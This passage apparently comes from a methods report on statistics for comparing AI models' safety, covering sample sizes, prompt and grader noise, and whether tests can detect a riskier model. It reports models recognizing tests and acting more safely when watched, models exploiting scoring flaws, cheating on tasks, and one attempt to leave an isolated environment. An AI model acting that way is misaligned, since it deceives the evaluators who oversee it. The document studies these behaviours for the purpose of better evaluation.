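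Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a harm rate of 0.1% is as likely as one of 0.05%, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate from 1 to only 0.77. To justify release, the odds would have to fall to 0.01, which takes a clean result on about 9,200 prompts.

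Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest, the smallest, uses safe prompts to see whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test. The percentages therefore describe what a suite of a given size could detect and do not rank the suites by quality. They are also calculated as if the prompts were independent, but many prompts are variations on the same template, so a suite is less informative than its size suggests.

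Expert attacks can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an expert's attack campaign has a 90% chance of getting a harmful response from a dangerous model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. One failed campaign then lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. But the campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the last. Evaluators also have to measure the 90% and 10% success rates on other models first.

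### Counting milder events instead

When a harm is too rare to count, an evaluator can count a more frequent event that comes before it. Suppose a model gives partial help on 5% of weapons requests, and 1 in 50 of these answers contains a complete plan, so that complete plans appear in 0.1% of responses. Ruling out a 50% increase in complete plans takes about 84,000 requests per model, compared with about 1,600 to rule out a 50% increase in partial help, from 5% to 7.5%.

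The smaller test supports the same conclusion only if the same share of partial answers contains a complete plan with both models. If 1 in 25 of the new model's partial answers contains one, the rate of complete plans doubles to 0.2% while partial help stays at 5%, and the new model will usually pass the smaller test. A more capable model could easily differ from the old one in this way. Kaur draws the same condition from the use of surrogates in medicine.

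Evaluators can also split a dangerous task into steps, such as those an AI agent would need to set up its own servers. They set up the situation at the start of each step and run the agent from there, so they can test the last step without waiting for the agent to reach it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such tests establish when no run succeeds, which depends on what the agent loses after a failed attempt. If each of four steps succeeds 1% of the time and the agent can make 100 attempts, its chance of finishing is about one in a million when every failure sends it back to the beginning, and about 1.8% when it keeps its progress.

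The same test results can support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. From ten unsuccessful runs at each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent had at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, provided each failure erased all progress. If the agent kept its progress, the conclusion held for only 10 attempts.

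Both conclusions rest on what they call the transport assumption, that no step is ever easier in real use than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever happened earlier. The tests do not check this. Suppose one attacker in a hundred knows a trick that gets the agent through every step, and the other 99 always fail. If the evaluator tests each step with a new attacker, each step has a 1% success rate, and multiplying the rates for a two-step task gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, when the true risk is 1 in 100. Both conclusions also assume that the agent cannot skip a step or reach the goal by another route, but a new model may find a way to do so even if the old one never did.

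Comparing two models step by step requires a tighter margin at each step, because the increases allowed at each step multiply. A ratio margin of 1.4 at each of four steps would let the chance of completing all four in a single run rise by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. To keep the increase for the whole task below 1.4, the evaluator would need a margin of about 1.09 at each step. Testing that margin with 90% power would take about 5,700 successes per step, divided between the two models.

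## How much uncertainty do prompts, formats and graders add?

In the running example, the new model passed the simpler version of the paired test because its upper limit of 1.95 points was just below the margin of 2. That limit allows for chance in which requests the evaluator drew and how the models answered them, but not for choices that applied to every request. The evaluator used the same instruction, answer format, scaffold and grader for all 1,000 requests. Another evaluator could reasonably have made different choices and found a different result.

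| Source of variation | What another evaluator might have done | Do more requests reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Drawn another 1,000 from the same population | Yes |
| Answers | Sent the same request again and got a different answer | Yes |
| Wording | Put a different instruction above every request | No |
| Answer format | Asked for free text instead of a multiple-choice answer | No |
| Scaffold | Let the model call tools or check its own work | No |
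| Grader | Used a different grading model or scoring rule | No |

### Repeated answers to one request

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise, and calls the variation that comes from the choice of questions data noise. Let A be a model's result on question x, for instance 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response, and let ε stand for the randomness in its answer. The total variance is

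Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The data variance, Var_x(E_ε[A]), measures how much the model's average result changes between questions. The prediction variance, E_x(Var_ε[A]), measures how much its results change when it answers the same question again. The same equation holds for the difference between two models' results on each question.

An evaluator can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Repeating questions does not reduce data noise, but pairing does. Wang shows the gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

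| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error, in points | Smallest significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either remedy alone lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because they reduce different sources of noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons, across more than 100,000 pairs of models.

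The standard error of 0.74 points in the running example includes both data noise and prediction noise. Suppose each accounts for half of the variance. If both models answered every request five times and the observed difference stayed at 0.5 points, the standard error would fall to 0.57 points and the upper limit to about 1.6. More repetition could not lower the limit below about 1.5, because the data noise would remain. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the split may be different in a safety test. For example, a model that refuses the same requests every time has little prediction noise for repetition to remove.

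Setting the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) close to zero is a poor substitute for averaging. On another coding test, CRUXEval, Wang found that most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. If customers use the model at a higher temperature, the evaluator would also be testing a setting they don't use.

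### Requests that resemble one another

Additional requests are worth less when many of them are variations on a few templates. Suppose the 1,000 requests come from 50 templates, with 20 requests each. If the new model has a weakness for one template, it may fail on several of those 20 requests at once. The variance of the observed difference then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of requests per template and r is the correlation between the new-minus-old results of two requests from the same template. If r is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error rises from 0.74 to 1.26 points and the upper limit to about 3.0, as if the evaluator had only 345 independent requests. A template that is equally hard for both models does no damage, because only the differences matter.

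Evaluators can account for this with a clustered standard error, which treats the template rather than the request as the independent unit. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that these standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that evaluation sets often draw on only two to ten sources. Statistical corrections help, but they still depend on the clusters in the sample. The paper instead estimates the variation between sources from earlier results.

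Paraphrases of one question should also count as a single independent observation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of each of 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs. It treats the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent.

### When a wording effect cancels

Suppose an instruction placed above every request raises both models' failure rates by 3 points, from 5% to 8% and from 5.5% to 8.5%. The difference is still 0.5 points, so the wording has no effect on the comparison. If the instruction raises only the new model's rate, the difference becomes 3.5 points. A non-inferiority test is therefore vulnerable only to the part of a wording effect that differs between the models:

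observed difference = d + (w_new − w_old) + sampling error,

where d is the true difference averaged over all the wordings the claim covers, and w_new and w_old are the effects of the chosen wording on each model.

If the evaluator draws V wordings at random and divides the requests equally among them, the standard error is

SE = √(s² + τ² / V).

Here s is the sampling error, 0.74 points, and τ is the standard deviation of w_new − w_old across wordings. Suppose τ is 1.5 points. With one wording, the standard error is √(0.74² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.67 points and the upper limit is 0.5 + 1.96 × 1.67 ≈ 3.8 points. With ten wordings, the standard error falls to 0.88 and the upper limit to 2.2. The new model passed when the evaluator ignored wording, but it fails in both of these cases.

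The table gives the upper limit for other designs, assuming that the observed difference stays at 0.5 points and the models disagree on the same share of requests.

| Wordings | 1,000 requests | 4,000 requests | 40,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

With a single wording, even 40,000 requests leave the upper limit at 3.4 points, because every request shares the error from that wording. Ten wordings and 4,000 requests are enough to pass the test. The extra wordings need not take more compute, since each request still goes to each model once.

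Whether to count this variance depends on what the test is meant to estimate. If every customer gets the same system prompt, that prompt is part of the system being tested, and the evaluator should test it alone. If the claim covers instructions that customers write themselves, a test with one instruction has a sample size of one and can't measure how much results vary between instructions.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors in the paper's examples were 40 to 60% smaller than ones that included the variation from graders, prompts and temperature. In a revised version, the shortfall is 53 to 70% for the examples on safety and political ideology. A standard error that is 50% too small has to be doubled. But Messing's percentages mostly concern the score from a single evaluation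 setup, not a difference between two models. They don't justify doubling the interval in a paired comparison, where some of the missing variance would cancel.

Messing also showed that collecting more data can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing simulated evaluations with one grader and one prompt, using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two responses is better. The 95% intervals contained the average over all graders and prompts about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but less than 80% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result for that one grader and prompt.

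Messing's best evidence on two models in the same scaffold comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The benchmark's published intervals account only for variation between repeated runs of those tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds and found that the effect of a scaffold on a model's score varied from model to model with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two models is √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points, over three times the value in the running example. Once Messing allowed for this variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but a safety evaluator has no reason to assume a smaller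 effect without checking.

A developer can also exploit wording effects. If results vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, trying ten wordings and reporting only the most favourable one lowers the measured difference by about 2.3 points on average. In an otherwise precise test, a new model that is worse by 2 points would then look slightly safer than the old one. Messing cites an analysis that found 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch, of which only the top scorer was published. The evaluator should therefore fix the wordings, the margin and the error rate before the test.

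### The same models in different scaffolds and formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest direct test of these effects on safety scores. It covers six models, which are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which produced 60,112 scored evaluations in total. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and an equivalence margin of 2 points in either direction before collecting the data.

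Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the draft answer. Map-reduce splits the question into smaller tasks, gives each to a separate model call that receives only that task, and combines the results. A follow-up experiment with five models compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions.

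| Change in the evaluation | Questions and models | Change in measured safety, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to ReAct | Four benchmarks, six models | −0.8 |
| Direct to multi-agent | Four benchmarks, six models | −0.8 |
| Direct to map-reduce | Four benchmarks, six models | −7.3 |
| Direct to map-reduce | Sycophancy, Opus 4.6 | −16.8 |
| Direct to map-reduce | Sycophancy, Llama 4 | +18.8 |
| Multiple choice to open-ended | Bias, five models | +4.8 |
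| Multiple choice to open-ended | Sycophancy, five models | +19.6 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered measured safety by a statistically significant 0.8 points, but both passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce failed it, with an interval from −8.1 to −6.4 points. This scaffold often dropped the answer options when it split up a question, so some of the apparent loss of safety came from turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

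Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than most of the scaffold changes did. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so each figure combines a change in the question with a change in the scoring. The figures therefore do not show that a model becomes safer when it answers in its own words. The direction of the effect also varied, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 9.2 points in the open-ended version.

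A comparison is affected most when the two models move in opposite directions, as Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 did. If a company replaced Llama 4 with Opus 4.6, switching from direct answers to map-reduce would raise the new-minus-old difference in sycophancy failures by 16.8 + 18.8 = 35.6 points, nearly 18 times a margin of 2 points. Format also reversed the ranking of two models, with GPT-5.2 scoring best on sycophancy in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 scoring best in open-ended form. The average over six models hides these differences, so a scaffold that passes on average may still be unacceptable for the model a company plans to release.

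Gringras also estimated how reliably a single safety score combining the benchmarks distinguishes the models across conditions, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with both a worthless score and a very good one. Gringras concludes that developers should not base release decisions on such a score. This is reasonable because the interval is so wide, but the study does not establish that the score is unreliable.

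Two versions from the same developer would probably respond to scaffolds more similarly than Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 do, so 35.6 points may be much more than a typical upgrade would show. Gringras built most of the evaluation software with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model. The format experiment was exploratory. One of the problems found in the data was that 2,000 sycophancy records labelled Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras excluded them, but an evaluator who missed this error when comparing successive versions would have an invalid result, because the old model would be compared with itself.

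### Scoring rules and graders

Evaluators can reach different results from identical transcripts. Gringras rescored the responses using a simple search for refusal keywords instead of a language model grader. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In another case, a programming error in the scoring produced a false 48-point gap, which Gringras found by reading individual responses alongside their scores.

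Counting cheating as success instead of failure raised METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to more than 270. This effect would not cancel out in a comparison with an earlier model that cheated less. A confidence interval cannot account for this choice, because evaluators don't pick scoring rules at random. They have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and can then report whether the main alternative rule would change the verdict.

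When the grader is a language model, its error rates may also differ between the old and new models. Suppose both models fail on 5% of requests and the grader recognizes 90% of those failures. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the old model's safe responses but 2% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model repeats more of the request when it refuses. The measured failure rates are then 5.45% and 6.4%, a difference of almost one percentage point between equally safe models. If the grader instead wrongly flagged more of the old model's safe responses, it could hide a real increase in the failure rate.

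Graders seem to have mattered more in Messing's study than in Kaplan's, probably because Messing estimated how often responses were safe, while Kaplan measured how small models changed after extra training. Messing used three language models to grade 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, varying the grading prompt and temperature. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the models' own answers. A strict grader would move Messing's result, but Kaplan used the same grader before and after training, so its strictness cancelled out. Kaplan notes that this fails if the change is entirely of a kind the grader can't detect.

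Human labels can correct a grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a human-labelled calibration set essential for this. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that uses one to decide whether a model's true failure rate is below a tolerated rate α. People label a small set of responses, which lets the evaluator estimate the grader's true positive rate (TPR, the share of real failures it flags) and false positive rate (FPR, the share of safe responses it flags). A model exactly at the limit should have a measured failure rate of

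α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The model passes if its measured rate is far enough below α′ to allow for sampling error in both the graded responses and the human-labelled set.

For example, suppose the highest acceptable failure rate (α) is 7%, and the grader flags 90% of true failures (the TPR) and 2% of acceptable responses (the FPR). A model with a true failure rate of 7% would then have a measured rate (α′) of 8.16%. With 10,000 graded responses, known grader error rates and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the model passes if its measured rate is below about 7.6%, which corresponds to a true rate of 6.4%. If the evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates from 500 human-labelled responses, of which 25 are failures, the measured rate must be below about 6.6%, a true rate of 5.3%. Feng and colleagues call the performance lost by estimating the grader's error rates the "Oracle Gap".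 In this example most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set, so grading more responses automatically would hardly help.

Feng and colleagues test one model against a fixed tolerance. To compare two models, the evaluator would have to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each, because a difference in those rates would not cancel out in the comparison. In the running example, people could check both responses to all 55 requests where the models' results differ, and to a random sample of the other 945, where the grader may have missed a failure. Automatic grading with a correction can be more precise than human grading alone, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that this advantage is greatest when the rate being measured is near 50%, and the rate in the example is 5%.

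### Hierarchical models and narrower claims

An evaluator who varies several things at once can separate their effects with a hierarchical model. Messing's version treats each result as the sum of an overall average, the effects of the request, wording, temperature and model, interactions between pairs of these, and leftover noise. The interaction between wording and model is how much a wording's effect differs from one model to another. When two models are compared on the same wordings, the effects they share cancel, and this interaction adds twice its variance, divided by the number of wordings, to the variance of the estimated difference.

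After estimating these variances in a pilot, the evaluator can use the same formula to predict the standard error of other designs. For the AILuminate data, Messing calculated that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

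Such a model can't make up for too few wordings. With only three, Messing's 95% intervals contained the true value 80 to 90% of the time. A simulation method called the parametric bootstrap restored the correct rate. In the running example with ten wordings, the limit of 2.2 points holds only if the evaluator already knows τ. An evaluator who had to estimate the variation from the ten wording-level differences would need a multiplier of about 2.26 instead of 1.96, which would raise the limit to about 2.5.

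The wordings tested must also resemble a random sample of the wordings the claim covers. A researcher who writes ten polite versions of the same instruction learns little about how the models respond to a hostile one. Messing's decomposition omits the interaction between the tested model and the grader, so an evaluator comparing two models would have to add it or check the grader separately on each model.

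Scaffolds and formats are harder to sample because a product usually has a few, chosen deliberately. The developer should test each configuration that customers will use and require the new model to pass in all of them, which reduces statistical power in the same way as requiring a pass in every area of harm. If the developer can test only one configuration, it should limit its claim to that configuration.

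Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, after training it on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a developer that has tested a new model only with reasoning on has not shown that it is no riskier for those operators.

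## Would the test have noticed a more dangerous model?

A new model can pass a non-inferiority test because it is no worse than the old one, or because the evaluation could not have shown that it was worse. The failure rates and the confidence interval may look the same either way.

In the second case, the evaluation lacks assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which ICH drafted, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The European Medicines Agency defines it as the ability to detect any difference between the two treatments, a definition that also suits comparisons of risk.

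Finding a difference proves that a trial could detect one, but passing a non-inferiority trial does not, so the FDA asks for two other kinds of evidence. Earlier trials of similar design should have regularly distinguished effective treatments from weaker ones, and the researchers should have run the new trial well enough to preserve that ability. The guidance is stricter about safety. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular adverse event should ordinarily include a treatment that does, because otherwise nobody knows whether the trial would have detected the event.

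### Why carelessness helps the new model

Suppose the old model fails on 5% of requests and the new one on 10%, but a programming error sends half of each model's requests to the other model. Both sets of responses then have a failure rate of about 7.5%. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 percentage points and 4,000 requests per model, the new model would pass more than 90% of the time. The same error would not help a developer trying to prove that a model is safer. *Through the looking glass* warns that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless" and describes the same failure in a trial with botched randomization.

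Some testing errors make it harder for a new model to pass. The FDA notes that poor measurement can increase the variance and widen the confidence interval, and noise from wording and format has the same effect. The dangerous errors are those that make the two results look more alike. In medicine, these include patients who skip their drugs, patients who would have recovered anyway, and doctors who misclassify outcomes. Researchers who hope to show a difference have a strong incentive to remove these errors, but the FDA observes that those who hope to show no difference have a much weaker one. A developer that wants its new model to pass likewise has little reason to look for harder test cases.

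### Easy cases, weak attacks and leaked questions

An evaluation loses sensitivity if many of its cases are so easy that even a much worse model would handle them safely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are so blatantly harmful that both models always refuse, and on the other 100 the old model fails 5 times and the new one 10 times. The failure rate on the difficult requests has doubled, but the overall rate has risen only from 0.5% to 1%. If the samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase has an upper limit of about 1.3 points, so the new model passes at a margin of 2 points. The overall rate is accurate if real users send blatant requests in the same proportion, but if the evaluator added them because they were easy to write, they only make the difference between the models look smaller.

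A model can have a low failure rate even when the test cases are hard enough to expose failures in other models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time, which shows that the scenarios can reveal the behaviour. If every model had scored below 1%, nobody could have told whether the models behaved well or the scenarios gave them too little reason to cheat.

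In tests of dangerous abilities, a task can't show which model is more capable if neither model can complete it or both complete it every time. Kaplan therefore advises writing questions on which the model's starting score is neither the lowest nor the highest possible.

An evaluator can also miss an ability by making too little effort to bring it out. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. When asked about the likely motive behind an interaction, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the records from two benchmarks as tests. When asked where the same records came from, it classed more than 89% as tests. An evaluator who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

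Prompts that work well on the old model may not work on the new one. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, which earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1, understated some other models' ability. They instead set aside a fifth of their records to find the best questions for each model. Safety evaluators could tune attack prompts the same way, with equal effort on each model. If they reuse the attacks they developed against the old model, the new one may look safer only because nobody has looked for its weaknesses.

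Once test cases are public, they or discussions of them may end up in a model's training data. The new model usually has later training data, so its data is more likely to include them. This raises the score on a test of ability. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When it reran them without the leaked answers, the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. On a safety test, familiarity would instead lower the failure rate, and the effect could be much larger if a developer had trained the model on the same requests. Evaluators can keep some cases private and check whether the new model's advantage disappears on them.

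### How grader errors shrink a difference

A grader that makes the same mistakes with both models can still hide part of the difference between them. By the formula from Feng and colleagues, the measured failure rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true rate. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the first term cancels in the comparison, but the factor TPR − FPR remains. Written in terms of sensitivity (the TPR, or share of real failures flagged) and specificity (1 − FPR, or share of safe responses left alone), this gives

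measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the multiplier is 0.75, so the measured difference is a quarter smaller than the true one. If the true rates are 5% and 7%, the measured rates are 8.75% and 10.25%. The new model is worse by the full margin of 2 points but appears worse by only 1.5.

A larger sample makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong difference. The table gives the chance that this unacceptable model passes when the samples are independent.

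| Requests per model | Perfect grader | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 23% |
| 40,000 | 2.5% | 67% |

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can also multiply the margin by 0.75 and require the measured difference to be below 1.5 points. The test then needs about 7,500 requests per model, instead of 2,500, to have 90% power.

If the grader misses 20% of each model's failures but raises no false alarms, both measured failure rates fall by a fifth and their ratio stays the same. If it also wrongly flags 5% of non-failures (a specificity of 95%), the ratio in the example falls from 1.4 to 1.17.

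Kaplan argues that a shared grader's biases cancel. This therefore holds for a constant error, such as a fixed number of false alarms, but not for this shrinkage. In Kaplan's own study, a grader checked medical answers of known quality and flagged 77% of the harmful ones and none of the correct ones, so a measured difference between two models would be 23% too small. The grader flagged 54% of the answers from the most harmfully trained version of one model. If its error rates were the same on those answers, about 70% of them were harmful.

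The grader's expectations can also affect the results. The FDA warns that doctors who know every patient is receiving a potentially active drug may tend to read blood pressure as normal. A grader who knows that both models have had safety training might similarly mark an ambiguous answer as safe. To check for this, the evaluator can mix known failures into the responses without telling the grader and count how many the grader catches.

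### Models that recognize a test

Even with a perfect grader, evaluation awareness can hide a difference in risk between the two models. This can happen, for example, if each model behaves safely whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise fails as often as it would in real use.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in real use | 2% | 5% |
| Share of tests that the model recognizes | 10% | 60% |
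| Failure rate in the evaluation | 2% × 0.9 = 1.8% | 5% × 0.4 = 2.0% |

The true difference is 3 points, but the evaluator observes 0.2. With 1,000 independent requests per model, the upper confidence limit is about 1.4 points, so the new model passes at a margin of 2 points.

If both models recognized 60% of the tests, the observed rates would be 0.8% and 2%. The difference would still be too small, but the ratio would be 2.5, as in real use. A margin stated as a ratio therefore protects against awareness that the two models share, but not against a rise in awareness from one model to the next, which in the table reduces the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.1.

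In principle, the evaluator could exclude the tests that the models recognized. The old model would then have 18 failures in 900 tests and the new one 20 in 400, which gives the true rates of 2% and 5%. But a model may recognize a test without writing that it does, so Li and colleagues treat written awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. Models may also recognize the most extreme scenarios most often, so excluding those tests could remove the gravest harms from the comparison.

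Li and colleagues tested how well 12 models could tell 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The models were asked directly, so the results don't show how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then act differently.

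System cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, contain more direct measurements. Anthropic looked for internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the card hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

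As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 both failed on 2% of tests, and awareness of being tested had turned 35% and 43% of their would-be failures into safe responses. Their real failure rates would be about 3.1% and 3.5%. The rise in awareness would have hidden a 14% increase, far less than in the invented example. It could have hidden more if the model mostly recognizes the tests it would otherwise fail.

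Other developers report the same trend. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. This matches the pattern in the table, although scores would also be similar if nothing had changed. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's model is much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

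Such mentions can become more frequent for other reasons. They rose by about 30% from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, says the company attributed this rise mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Internal measurements suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

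Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real programming work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the tests and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

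The success rate depended on whether the model correctly identified the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they recognized a test of respect for warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. A new model that was merely better at identifying the purpose would therefore look safer than the old one. The researchers matched the tests to real cases only approximately, so part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

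Two successive models can react very differently to the same cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, so the newer model's apparent advantage doubled from 23 to 46 points. The results come from a single scenario, and peralice calls them very tentative.

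Some evaluators have refused to draw conclusions from tests that a model recognized as tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it did not publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model was clearly aware it was being tested in all three core scenarios. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar reason. Withholding a conclusion is more honest than reporting a pass, and a non-inferiority test should allow for it.

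### Why the old model must run again

A developer could save money by comparing the new model with the old model's published score. That comparison would depend on the constancy assumption, which is that the old score would hold under the conditions of the new test.

Many things can change between two evaluations of AI models. Suppose skilled attackers tested the old model last year and it failed on 8% of requests. This year a less experienced team tests the new model, which fails on 5%. The new model appears to be 3 percentage points safer. But if the new team also tested the old model and it failed on only 3%, the new model would be 2 points worse. A more lenient grader could cause the same mistake. Stronger attacks or a stricter grader would make the new model look worse than it is.

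The old model may have changed, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even an unchanged model can give different results on different servers. In Kaplan's own study, one such model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, more than the margin in the running example.

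The evaluator should run both models in the same period, on the same equipment, with the same graders and equally skilled attackers. Sending the requests to the two models in random order helps prevent a temporary server fault from affecting only one of them.

The old model's earlier score is still useful as a check. The European Medicines Agency expects companies to compare the existing drug's results, the types of patients, protocol deviations and missing data with those from previous trials. In the example, the old model's score fell from 8% to 3%, so the evaluator would know that this year's attacks were weaker and that even the fresh comparison might have missed a difference. The agency considers such discrepancies especially important when the confidence interval ends close to the margin.

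### Adding a model known to be dangerous

In a three-arm trial, researchers compare the new drug, the existing drug and a placebo. If the existing drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial has assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients go without a treatment that works. The design may be acceptable if the disease is transient or progresses slowly, and a short delay in treatment does no lasting harm.

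An AI evaluator can include a model without safeguards as a positive control without harming any patients. The developer does have to take care to contain the model and its answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models that had tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. Outside evaluators may not have access to a version without safeguards. They could use an openly available model instead, though its answers might be easier or harder to grade than the new model's.

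A model without safeguards is often too easy to detect to be a good check of the test's sensitivity. Suppose it fails on 80% of requests, compared with 5% for the old model. A grader that missed 70% of failures would report 24% against 1.5%, and the evaluator might conclude that the test works well. But the same grader would shrink a true difference of 2 percentage points to 0.6.

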